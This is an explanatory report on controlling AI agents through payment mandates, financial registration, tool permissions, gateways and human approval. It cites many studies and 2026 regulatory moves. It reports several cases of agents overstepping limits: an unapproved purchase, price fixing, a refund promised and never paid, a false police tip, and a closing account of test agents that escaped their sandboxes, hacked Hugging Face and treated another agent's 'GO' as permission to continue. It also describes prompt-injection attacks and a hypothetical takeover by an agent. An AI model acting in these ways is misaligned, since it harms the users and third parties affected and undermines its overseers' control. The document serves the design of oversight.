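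S + p ≤ $10 and Sⱼ + p ≤ $2

The agent buys a company filing, a patent search, a price history, a map and a news archive from five providers at $2 each. After the first purchase, it cannot pay the first provider any more, although $8 of the budget remains. After the fifth, total spending S reaches $10 and the system refuses further payments. The $2 cap per provider means that a dishonest provider can take at most a fifth of the budget, unless it operates under more than one name.

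Even this simple mandate is awkward to write. AP2 can limit each payment to $2 and all payments to $10, but its standard limits don't cap the total paid to each payee. The researcher could sign five $2 mandates, one for each provider, if they knew in advance which five the agent would need. An AgentCore session can apply the $10 limit but not the $2 one. Dakota, a payments platform, offers caps for each payee. If a customer changes the type of payee a rule covers, Dakota requires the new rule to have an overall ceiling too.

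The larger problem appears when the agent delegates. Suppose it starts 1,000 sub-agents, and each receives the same mandate with its own counter. Together they can spend 1,000 × $10 = $10,000, and a single provider can collect 1,000 × $2 = $2,000. No individual payment breaks a rule. To keep the task at $10, all the sub-agents must draw on one counter:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀ ≤ $10

where s₁ is what the first sub-agent has spent, and so on. That leaves an average of one cent each, so the researcher would have to decide whether the task really needs 1,000 helpers.

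A shared counter must also handle simultaneous payments. If $8 of a $10 limit has been spent and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, both see $2 left. If both then pay $2, total spending reaches $12 unless the system checks again as each payment arrives. Dakota checks again, and describes its balance figure as advisory for this reason.

AP2 enforces this less strictly. It forbids an agent from using one mandate for several overlapping purchases, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as untrusted. Card networks and processors may reject such purchases but are not required to. Version 0.2 also does not cover delegation between agents, so it provides no standard way to hold 1,000 sub-agents to one total spending limit.

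### How agents have handled money

In the best-known failure, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator bought eggs without the user's approval. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest dozen he could have delivered, and it ordered a dozen through his Instacart account for $31.43, including delivery charges and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

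The safeguard depended on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. That rate is good for a model's habit but poor for a control meant to stop every unapproved action. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the model had no mandate to buy anything, and a payment system that required one would have refused the order.

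Anthropic gave an agent more responsibility in *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The agent chose stock, set prices, dealt with customers and asked humans to do the physical work. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, gave discounts when staff pressed for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

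A spending cap would have limited how many cubes the agent bought, but it would not have affected the discounts or the prices. An agent that sells needs other limits, such as a minimum margin and a ceiling on refunds.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of its costs and made it follow fixed procedures before quoting a price. After these changes, few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial concessions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. So an AI approver from the same family of models is weak protection, at least when it shares the first agent's tendency to please customers.

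In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded with each other to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Users could therefore keep losing out even if every trade stayed within budget.

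Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested buying agents on a larger scale, in a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The buyers tended to take the first acceptable offer, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times more from replying quickly than from having a better product. When some sellers tried manipulation, including prompt injection, several models sent all their payments to those sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Models newer than these 2025 ones may do better, but the large differences between the models tested are a reason to base the spending cap on an agent's worst-case performance.

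Better models make more money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it also fixed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. A cap on outgoing payments would not prevent either practice, and withholding a refund reduces the agent's spending.

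### Approving each purchase

A user or company could avoid many of these problems by approving every purchase, but this may defeat the purpose of having an agent, or people may stop reading the requests. The café agent from the previous section makes three purchases a night, or 90 a month. Checking each one for two minutes would take the owner three hours a month, perhaps longer than placing the orders, while a two-second check would be worth little.

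Shavit and colleagues predicted in 2023 that users would approve requests hastily. The evidence since then comes mostly from work other than shopping, such as coding, where experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted it more often. Nobody has shown that shoppers behave the same way, but a £14 milk order seems at least as easy to approve without checking as a change to a program.

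Payment systems are being designed to request users' approval less often and at better moments. With AP2, a user can approve spending limits once and let the agent shop unattended. If a shop or card company cannot tell whether a purchase falls within those limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the actual basket. Mastercard's standard likewise lets merchants judge whether they need extra confirmation when an agent acts alone. This focuses users' attention on unusual purchases, though shops have a commercial reason not to interrupt a sale.

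A price threshold is simpler. The café's £200 rule reduces 90 requests a month to about three, which an owner can reasonably be expected to read. But on its own the rule is easy to get around, because an agent can split a £1,000 order into five orders of £200. The £2,000 monthly budget limits the loss. An owner who cannot afford to lose £2,000 in a bad month should lower the budget before adding more approval requests.

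## Financial rules and registration for agents

A budget protects the person who sets it, but it doesn't restrain an owner who wants an agent to spend freely or prefers to keep its existence secret. Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, suggested that governments could use the payment system to control agents in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog. The blog publishes employees' own views, not the Bank's.

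### Money as a chokepoint

Denton starts from the rules on computing power. Advanced chips are fairly easy to regulate because governments can detect, count and withhold them, and because few companies make them. But those rules mainly affect training, not the tools people give a finished model, and Denton argues that money may prove to be a crucial one. An agent with money can rent servers, buy advertising or hire people for jobs it can't do.

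Payments have the same four features as chips. Banks can count, see and refuse them, and most pass through a few companies, such as Visa, Stripe and the messaging network SWIFT. These services are chokepoints because many actors must use them, so their operators can watch or block payments. Governments already use them to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. Some people evade these rules, but Denton says enforcement only has to be centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult.

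Denton concludes that withdrawing financial access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'", because AI systems without it cannot act at a meaningful scale. That goes too far, since an agent on its owner's computer can write malware or send thousands of fraudulent emails without buying anything. His argument is much stronger for agents like Automaton, which have to pay for their own servers, and for harms that require a purchase.

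He also likes that financial access is easy to reverse. A regulator could let agents spend a little, watch what happens, and then loosen or tighten the rules.

### Denton's five measures

Denton would leave people's control over their own money as it is and put agents in a separate, more restricted tier. He lists five possible measures in a single sentence, so most of the design work remains.

The first measure is compulsory registration of agent-controlled wallets, meaning accounts or cryptocurrency wallets from which an agent can pay without a human approving each payment. The others depend on it, because a bank cannot apply special rules to agents until it knows which wallets they use.

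The second is tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A bank could give agents a separate interface with its own rate limits and off switch. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agent channel. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, a company could close the agent channel and keep serving people. But agents are learning to use websites built for humans, so companies may need to make the agent channel faster or more reliable than those websites so that agents use it.

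Third, regulators could restrict what agents may buy with the wallets they control and how much they may spend. A cap on each wallet fails if someone opens more wallets, as with sub-agents that each have their own budget. The cap would have to apply to the combined spending from all of a person's agent-controlled wallets, across every bank and wallet provider, and no single provider can see that total.

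Fourth, payment companies would flag unusual activity and escalate it. The main problem is false alarms. Suppose agents make a million payments a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the software catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. Staff would receive 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers to deal with this. Automated monitors would flag anomalies, a second automated system would freeze suspicious payments and gather evidence, and human experts would see only the hardest or most serious cases. That saves staff time, but a false alarm could still freeze an honest payment for a while.

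The last measure is a power, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold this power where financial stability is at stake, while consumer regulators ran the register and industry standards covered the interfaces. He also considers a new authority for agents. The power might be hard to use, because blocking every agent would stop the café's milk orders along with the dangerous payments. The more businesses relied on agents, the more disruption a shutdown would cause.

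### Tying an agent to a responsible person

A register is useful only if it leads to someone. Chan and colleagues, whose work Denton drew on, compare the problem to cars: a licence plate doesn't name the driver, but the authorities can look up who registered the vehicle. They propose three pieces of infrastructure:

- An identifier for each running copy of an agent, which could also link any sub-agents to the agent that started them.
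- Certificates attached to the identifier, stating for example which tools the agent can reach or how much autonomy it has. The issuer could revoke a certificate that was no longer true.
- Identity binding, which checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent or its actions.

The person's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

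A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out how a person could prove that an agent is acting for them. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. For the owner of the café, the process would go like this:

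1. She logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token identifying her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own with a unique identifier.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It might allow the agent to order food from wholesalers until 31 January.
4. When the agent places an order, the wholesaler checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permission.
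5. If something goes wrong, she revokes the delegation token, and the wholesaler refuses the next order.

A payment mandate records what an agent may buy, while these tokens also show a supplier whose agent it is dealing with. Revoking a token works only if suppliers check it each time. South and colleagues note that a service could skip the full login process to save time, but it then couldn't be sure that the token was still current.

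The tokens prove that the owner authorised an agent, but not that the same software is still running. A bank can't recognise an agent by its habits either, because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that uses the program's code as the agent's identity and produces a cryptographic proof that nobody has swapped the code. This would suit an agent whose code stays fixed, but one that edits its own code, as Automaton can, would presumably need a new identity after every edit.

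### What rules for automated traders offer

Long before language models, financial regulators were already dealing with software that spends money too fast for humans to follow. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Article 17 of the European Union's trading law MiFID II has applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and detailed technical standards supplement it.

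| Control | US market access rule | MiFID II, Article 17 and its standards | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer; price and size checks | Price limits; maximum order value and volume; a limit on messages | Caps on payment size, total and frequency |
| Who runs the checks | The broker, under its direct and exclusive control | The trading firm, and any firm whose access it uses | Bank, card company or wallet provider |
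| Identity | Only people and accounts the broker has approved may trade | The firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client | Agent identifier and delegation token |
| Emergency stop | The broker must block orders over the thresholds | A kill function that cancels any or all unexecuted orders | A block on new payments |
| Accountability | The chief executive certifies the controls each year | The firm notifies its regulator that it trades by algorithm | A named person in the wallet register |

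The most useful idea for agents is that the broker checks orders before they reach the market, whatever safeguards the customer's own software has. A bank could check transactions by a customer's agent in the same way.

A financial limit works only if software enforces it. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into its order system. In about 45 minutes, the system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades ended up, but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. A regulator could not have found this mistake by reading Knight's policy, so a regulator of agent payments would need to test that the caps block payments.

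The kill function works less well for agents' payments. It cancels unfilled orders, but many payments settle within seconds and a cryptocurrency transfer is usually irreversible, so blocking an agent's further payments does not recover money it has already sent.

The trading rules also rely on a small number of licensed firms with compliance staff. But an agent's owner may be a café or a teenager, and the agent can pay by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The duties would therefore have to fall mostly on payment companies, which would need a way to add up an agent's spending across all these companies.

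### Separate economies for people and agents

Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that researchers have attributed to automated trading, as a warning that agents could harm one another and then everyone else. They call the markets in which agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes.

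An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be safe but useless, since agents could not buy anything that people want. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest special currencies for agents, with controls on exchanging them for ordinary money. If a café owner converts £100 into agent credits and a faulty trading strategy wipes them out, she loses £100 and the damage spreads no further. This protection fails if the agent can borrow against its credits or top them up from her bank account, so the rules on credit and exchange matter more than the currency itself.

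No single company or government controls permeability. If one payment company restricts agents and another accepts them, business will move to the second. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials and mention a much stronger option, a law against dealing with unregistered agents. Such a law would give shops and banks a reason to check agents' registration, but a small shop could be punished for failing to spot a well-disguised agent.

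Donnat tried to make permeability something regulators could adjust. She divides the boundary between the two economies into six "gates": legal status, financial services, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. A regulator could open or close each gate, or let through only agents that met certain conditions. Her examples include the rule on credit described earlier and a requirement for human approval of every job accepted by an agent that plans and acts with high autonomy.

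She describes the effect of the gates with sets of actions:

A(actual) ⊆ A(practicable) ∩ A(authorised) ⊆ A(theoretical)

The theoretical set contains everything the agent's abilities would allow. The practicable set contains what its tools and the gates make possible, and the authorised set contains what the rules permit. If an agent knows how to trade derivatives but has no access to a derivatives market, those trades are in its theoretical set but not its practicable set. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ⊆ means "is contained in".

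Taken literally, the formula also implies that agents never break rules, since everything an agent does falls inside the authorised set. But Donnat writes that agents can act outside their norms and that enforcement is an open problem. Her framework is most convincing where a gate blocks an action, as when a bank refuses a payment, and weakest where it relies on a rule the agent could ignore.

Her extreme scenario shows why she wants regulators to consider the gates together. A company tells an agent to make a profit. The agent starts many sub-agents on unlimited computing power, borrows against their earnings and buys a majority of the company that deployed it, which lets it choose its own instructions. She assumes away the disclosure rules that would normally alert regulators long before such a takeover. Denying credit to agents that can start sub-agents would stop the takeover early. A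 closed legal gate would also stop it, because an agent that cannot own shares cannot take over a company in its own name.

### Whether an AI system can own property

Some US states have begun to explicitly deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also stop AI systems from owning property or running a company. Chan and colleagues take it as given that today's agents are not legal entities, though they mention an argument that sufficiently capable agents should eventually have legal rights.

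An AI system without legal personhood can't be a bank's customer, so any account it uses belongs to a person or a company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, automated software can still form a contract that binds the people or companies using it.

Cryptocurrency separates ownership from control more sharply. Anyone or anything that holds a wallet's secret key can spend its contents, regardless of who legally owns them. Utah's law would not stop an Automaton agent from making a payment, but it does make it harder for a creator to argue that the agent alone owns the money and is responsible for any trouble it causes.

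### Human fronts and shell companies

The bank account rule also gives agents, and the people behind them, a reason to hide. An agent could pay someone to open an account and hand over the password. The bank would check that person's real passport, and the agent's payments would look like a frequent shopper's.

A company makes a better front, because a bank expects it to make many payments and to let software handle them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that someone could create a company that nobody owns. The founder would write an operating agreement requiring a limited liability company to follow a program's decisions, then withdraw as its only member. Under the model US law for limited liability companies, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members, so the arrangement may not last. A founder who remained a member on paper but never intervened would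 avoid this problem.

Identity checks on companies are meant to identify the people who own or control them, and can easily miss software that makes the decisions. Those people have also become harder to identify in the United States since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to the federal government.

Banks could look for agents by checking for inhuman speed or odd hours, but an agent could slow down, and plenty of honest businesses pay bills at 3 a.m. Making registration attractive, for instance by giving registered agents higher limits, may work better than hunting for agents. Using a front only partly defeats Denton's scheme, because the authorities still have a real name. That name is much more useful if it belongs to the person who runs the agent than if it belongs to a student who rented out an account for £50.

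### Cryptocurrency

Denton argues that even with cryptocurrency, most meaningful economic activity still involves the regulated financial system. An agent paid in cryptocurrency usually has to convert it into ordinary money, and regulators can watch the exchanges where this happens. He also expects even decentralised networks to develop chokepoints, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

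Stablecoins support his argument because the largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze coins at a particular address, a more direct control than regulators have over cash. Bitcoin is harder to control because it has no issuer. EternalSeedBox, the self-copying system described earlier, spends Bitcoin directly on servers, so it never needs to convert it. An agent that also earned Bitcoin could avoid exchanges entirely. The remaining chokepoint would be the company renting out the servers, but only if that company checked its customers.

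So far this route appears to be little used. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm briefing from July, reports that transaction volumes on x402, the stablecoin payment system, had fallen materially, and raises the possibility that incentives rather than real demand had produced the early volumes. Low use makes the gap less urgent, though just a few capable agents could exploit it.

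### Surveillance of ordinary users

As these systems get better at identifying agents, they also reveal more about people. An agent that pays five cents for every article it reads leaves a record of its owner's interests that a monthly subscription would not. South and colleagues warn that identity providers such as Google or Facebook could track a person's agents from one service to the next. Chan and colleagues are concerned about whistleblowers and others who depend on anonymity.

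Engineers can reduce the exposure. An identity provider can give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that two shops cannot easily link their records of it. Tomašev and colleagues favour zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, which would stop the seller from raising the price to match.

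These protections conflict with some of Denton's measures. If nobody can link an agent's payments, nobody can notice that it has split one large transfer into fifty small ones, and a cap on the person behind the wallets becomes very hard to enforce. A compromise could let small payments stay private and require a traceable identity above a threshold, but agents could again split transfers to stay below it. A government that wants both strong caps and strong privacy will have to decide which harms are serious enough to justify tracing.

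### What regulators did in 2026

Central banks spent much of 2026 studying the problem. In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was running simulations that would include "herding", where many systems make the same move at once. Wallet caps do little to address that risk, since each agent could stay within its limit while thousands sold the same asset.

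Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further at a conference in Portugal in the summer, saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She added that having a human check every action was unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, most checks will have to be automatic, as they already are in share trading.

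In August, Singapore's central bank took the approach closest to that of the trading rules. It wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026).

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more cautious about how much is at stake today. Its *Agentic Payments*, published in September 2026, says these payments still have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage. The bank expects users to limit agents with maximum amounts and permitted payment methods, much as they do with a direct debit. It also worries that the technology is concentrating around a few protocols and platforms, making users dependent on non-European providers. Denton counts concentration as an advantage because it creates chokepoints, but a European regulator might find that the company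 at a chokepoint is under another government's authority.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done the most detailed work among these regulators. In October it announced plans for a framework that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports. Its guidance followed in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, describes three points that bear directly on Denton's proposals:

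- Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company built the AI system.
- A technology company whose agent moves money or arranges loans may need the FCA's authorisation, whatever the company calls itself.
- Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

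The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from a wallet controlled by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. That leaves the decision to each firm, so an agent rejected by one bank can try another. The FCA plans to work on the policy with companies in an "Agentic Policy Sprint".

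## Limits on tools and permissions

Financial rules do not cover actions that involve no payment. An agent with the wrong permissions can still delete a company's customer records or email a private document to a stranger. Operators prevent this by limiting the tools and systems an agent can access, using methods that security engineers developed for ordinary programs and staff.

Six controls do most of the work:

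- Allowed tools: the harness offers the agent only the functions on a list.
- Scoped credentials: the keys that the agent or its tools use open only what the task needs, and expire soon.
- A gateway: a program between the agent and its tools checks each call before passing it on, much as a payment system compares an order with a mandate.
- Isolation: the agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with little or no connection to the internet.
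- Graded approval: low-risk actions go ahead automatically, and riskier ones wait for a human.
- Revocation: the operator can withdraw all of the agent's access at once.

### A reference design from 2026

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines all six in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. Like the AP2 payment protocol, the design treats the agent as untrusted. It assumes that prompt injection has already succeeded. This is reasonable for an agent that constantly reads logs, because anyone who can get a line into a log can plant an instruction there.

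An agent's permissions depend on what a tool does and where the agent uses it. Engineers experiment on a development system, do trial runs on a staging system and serve customers from the live system, called production.

| What the tool does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs, settings and measurements | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change, or simulate one | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a human reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
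| Make a change | Automatic | Goes ahead, with a notification | Human approval |
| Delete | Human approval | Human approval | Blocked |

The limit in the second row saves the most trouble. An agent rarely needs permission to make a repair itself if it can draft one for an engineer to accept. The draft also leaves a history that makes the change easy to undo.

Podala Narasimha follows one request through the system, beginning with an alert that the checkout service in a live payments system is producing too many errors.

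1. A planning agent receives the alert. It never reads raw logs, which might contain planted instructions.
2. It asks a separate reading agent for a summary. The gateway lets the reader see the payments logs but change nothing, and the summary comes back marked as quoted data.
3. The planner requests a restart of the service. The gateway classes this as a disruptive action on a live system and holds the call.
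4. An engineer on duty sees the exact request and approves it. The gateway forwards it with a credential made for that request.
5. A tool server carries out the restart, after Kubernetes has checked the request against its own rules.
6. The system records every step under one identifier, from the alert to the restart.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the logs for agents to free up capacity by cutting the checkout service to zero copies. If the planner follows the instruction, the gateway blocks the call. The gateway has to check the details of the call, because the same tool can cut a service to five copies or to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the call through, Kubernetes rejects the request.

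The engineer's approval covers only one call. The gateway ties it to a hash of the tool and its settings, and the approval expires if unused. An agent with approval to restart the checkout service therefore can't use it for something else.

To revoke access, the operator cancels the agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, cuts its network connection and shuts it down, all in one rehearsed action. Cancelling the identity should be enough by itself, even if the agent's program keeps running, because the agent has no other way to reach the systems it manages.

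Revocation works less well when a system includes agents from more than one company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that a company controls the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. A retailer can shut off its own ordering agent, but not a supplier's agent that has already acted on the order.

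The reference design comes with no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down. Podala Narasimha also concedes that a permitted action can still be a bad one. For example, if the fault is in a database, an agent might repeatedly restart the checkout service, passing every check and making things worse. The design includes a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated failures and calls a human. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

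### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege is the long-standing security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Least agency concerns how much an agent may decide for itself once it has that access. Suppose a café owner gives two agents the same login for a wholesaler's website. They have equal privileges, but the first places orders on its own, while the second has less agency because it fills the basket and waits for her to confirm.

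The newer term, "least agency", comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks. In December 2025 it published a list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents this list as the next step after the project's earlier warnings about "excessive agency". According to the security company HUMAN Security, the document sets out least agency and observability as design principles before the ten risks. Aikido, another security company, summarises least agency as giving agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". The principle therefore limits what most researchers who try to measure these systems call autonomy.

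People already use the term "least agency" loosely. Podala Narasimha defines it as the smallest set of tools, actions and areas that a type of task needs, which is close to least privilege applied task by task. The approval table in the same design is closer to OWASP's idea. This could matter because a company might shorten an agent's tool list, say it follows least agency, and let the agent use the remaining tools unsupervised.

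A small incident from July 2026 shows why access rules are not enough. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The agent needed a browser for its task, so least privilege would still have allowed it one. A rule requiring it to stop before submitting any form would have prevented the false tip.

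### What a shorter tool list achieves

Many agents have far more tools than they need. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had 15 tools available when summarising a document but used only one. They built AgentWarden, which shortens the list of tools to suit each type of task and checks the calls the agent makes.

A test of AgentWarden covered 500 tasks, 100 of them adversarial. AgentWarden intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 26.2% of them, including all 70 attempts to run system commands. It also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. AgentWarden stopped 38 of the adversarial tasks and the model refused another 54, so the model's training prevented more of them than the tool controls did.

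The results were much worse on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection through emails and files, where AgentWarden gave almost no protection. Across 949 cases, the attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. The controls lowered the success rate on ordinary work only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.7%.

Sidik and Rokach explain that AgentWarden governs the calls an agent makes, while these attacks arrive in the text its tools return. A hijacked agent can presumably also do a lot of damage with the tools its task requires. For example, an agent that answers email must be able to send email, which may be all an attacker needs. The test covered one defence and one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a drop of 1.4 percentage points is weak support for relying on a tool list alone.

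### Harmless steps in a harmful order

A gateway that checks calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be routine, but together they could leak confidential data. Ordinary permissions don't depend on what the agent did earlier, so an agent with permission for both steps can always combine them.

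Kaptein and colleagues would have an outside program judge each proposed step in the light of the path, meaning the steps taken so far:

probability of a violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

The function f might return a low probability for an email if the agent has read only public web pages, and a high one for the same email if the agent has just opened the customer database. The organisation decides how much risk to accept before the program blocks the step or asks a human.

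A series of actions by several agents can break a rule even if each agent stays within its permissions. Suppose a bank must keep its advisory and trading departments' information apart, but its advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then passes a task to a trading agent. Only a program with access to both agents' actions can detect the breach.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its hardest practical problem is writing f. For example, a customer service agent reads a customer's record and then emails the customer many times a day, so a blanket ban on that sequence would stop the agent from doing its job. Kaptein and colleagues add that restrictions can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated, and they leave open how to calibrate the probabilities.

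A cruder rule relies on the observation that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: text from an untrusted source, access to something sensitive, and a way to send information out or change something. Podala Narasimha adopts this observation, which the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". An operator who removes any one of the three limits the damage without having to predict the order of the steps. However, many useful jobs, including customer service, need all three and so need a human as well.

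### Evidence before a consequential action

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes controlling only designated high-risk actions and leaving the agent free to reason and plan as it likes. The approach is modelled on how institutions treat doctors. To prescribe a controlled drug, a doctor needs a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions with other medicines, but nobody inspects the doctor's thoughts first.

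For an agent that wants to release new software to customers, the process has four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent services. One confirms that the software passed its tests and that they cover at least 80% of the code. Another confirms that at least two reviewers approved it and left no comments unresolved, and a third that a scan found no serious security flaws.
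3. The hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry date, then applies a fixed rule to the facts.
4. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. If anything is missing, it refuses.

The agent cannot forge a statement because it doesn't hold the signing keys, and it cannot reuse one because each carries the identifier of a single request. Requiring these statements catches mistakes that a gateway would miss. A gateway can check that an agent has called the prescribing tool with a plausible dose, but it has no record of the patient's other medications.

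The scheme has only a proof-of-concept implementation and no measurements. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful goal into legitimate steps, each backed by the required evidence, which is the case that worries Kaptein and colleagues. The hub verifies who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true. Collecting evidence takes time, so the method suits a few important actions but would be tedious for the thousands of minor ones that a path-based check could cover.

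### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs send their hardest cases to a human. As with purchases, a person who gets too many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If 50 agents at a large company each ask to make ten changes a day to live systems, reviewing the requests at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, the work of at least two full-time employees.

Kaptein and colleagues have two further objections to relying on a reviewer's approval. The agent may already have broken a rule by the time its request reaches the reviewer, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look innocent. The researchers would use approval sparingly, with software deciding when to ask for it and showing the reviewer the relevant steps that led to the request.

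Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. These reviewers were judging training material, not an agent's requests, but the mistake is similar to approving requests carelessly. The approval table above helps by reserving human attention for deletions and changes to live systems. It would help less at a company whose agents spend most of their time on live systems.

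### Agents that left their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real outside systems. All three were measuring how well models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect public products.

OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and, in most tests, away from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both limits in July. In trying to pass their tests, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

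METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved over a week. Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), found that 700 of the agents worked together on the attack and that the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

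In one exchange, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent posted "GO", and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Under Podala Narasimha's design, that message would not count as approval, because approval must come from a human, through the gateway, for one exact call.

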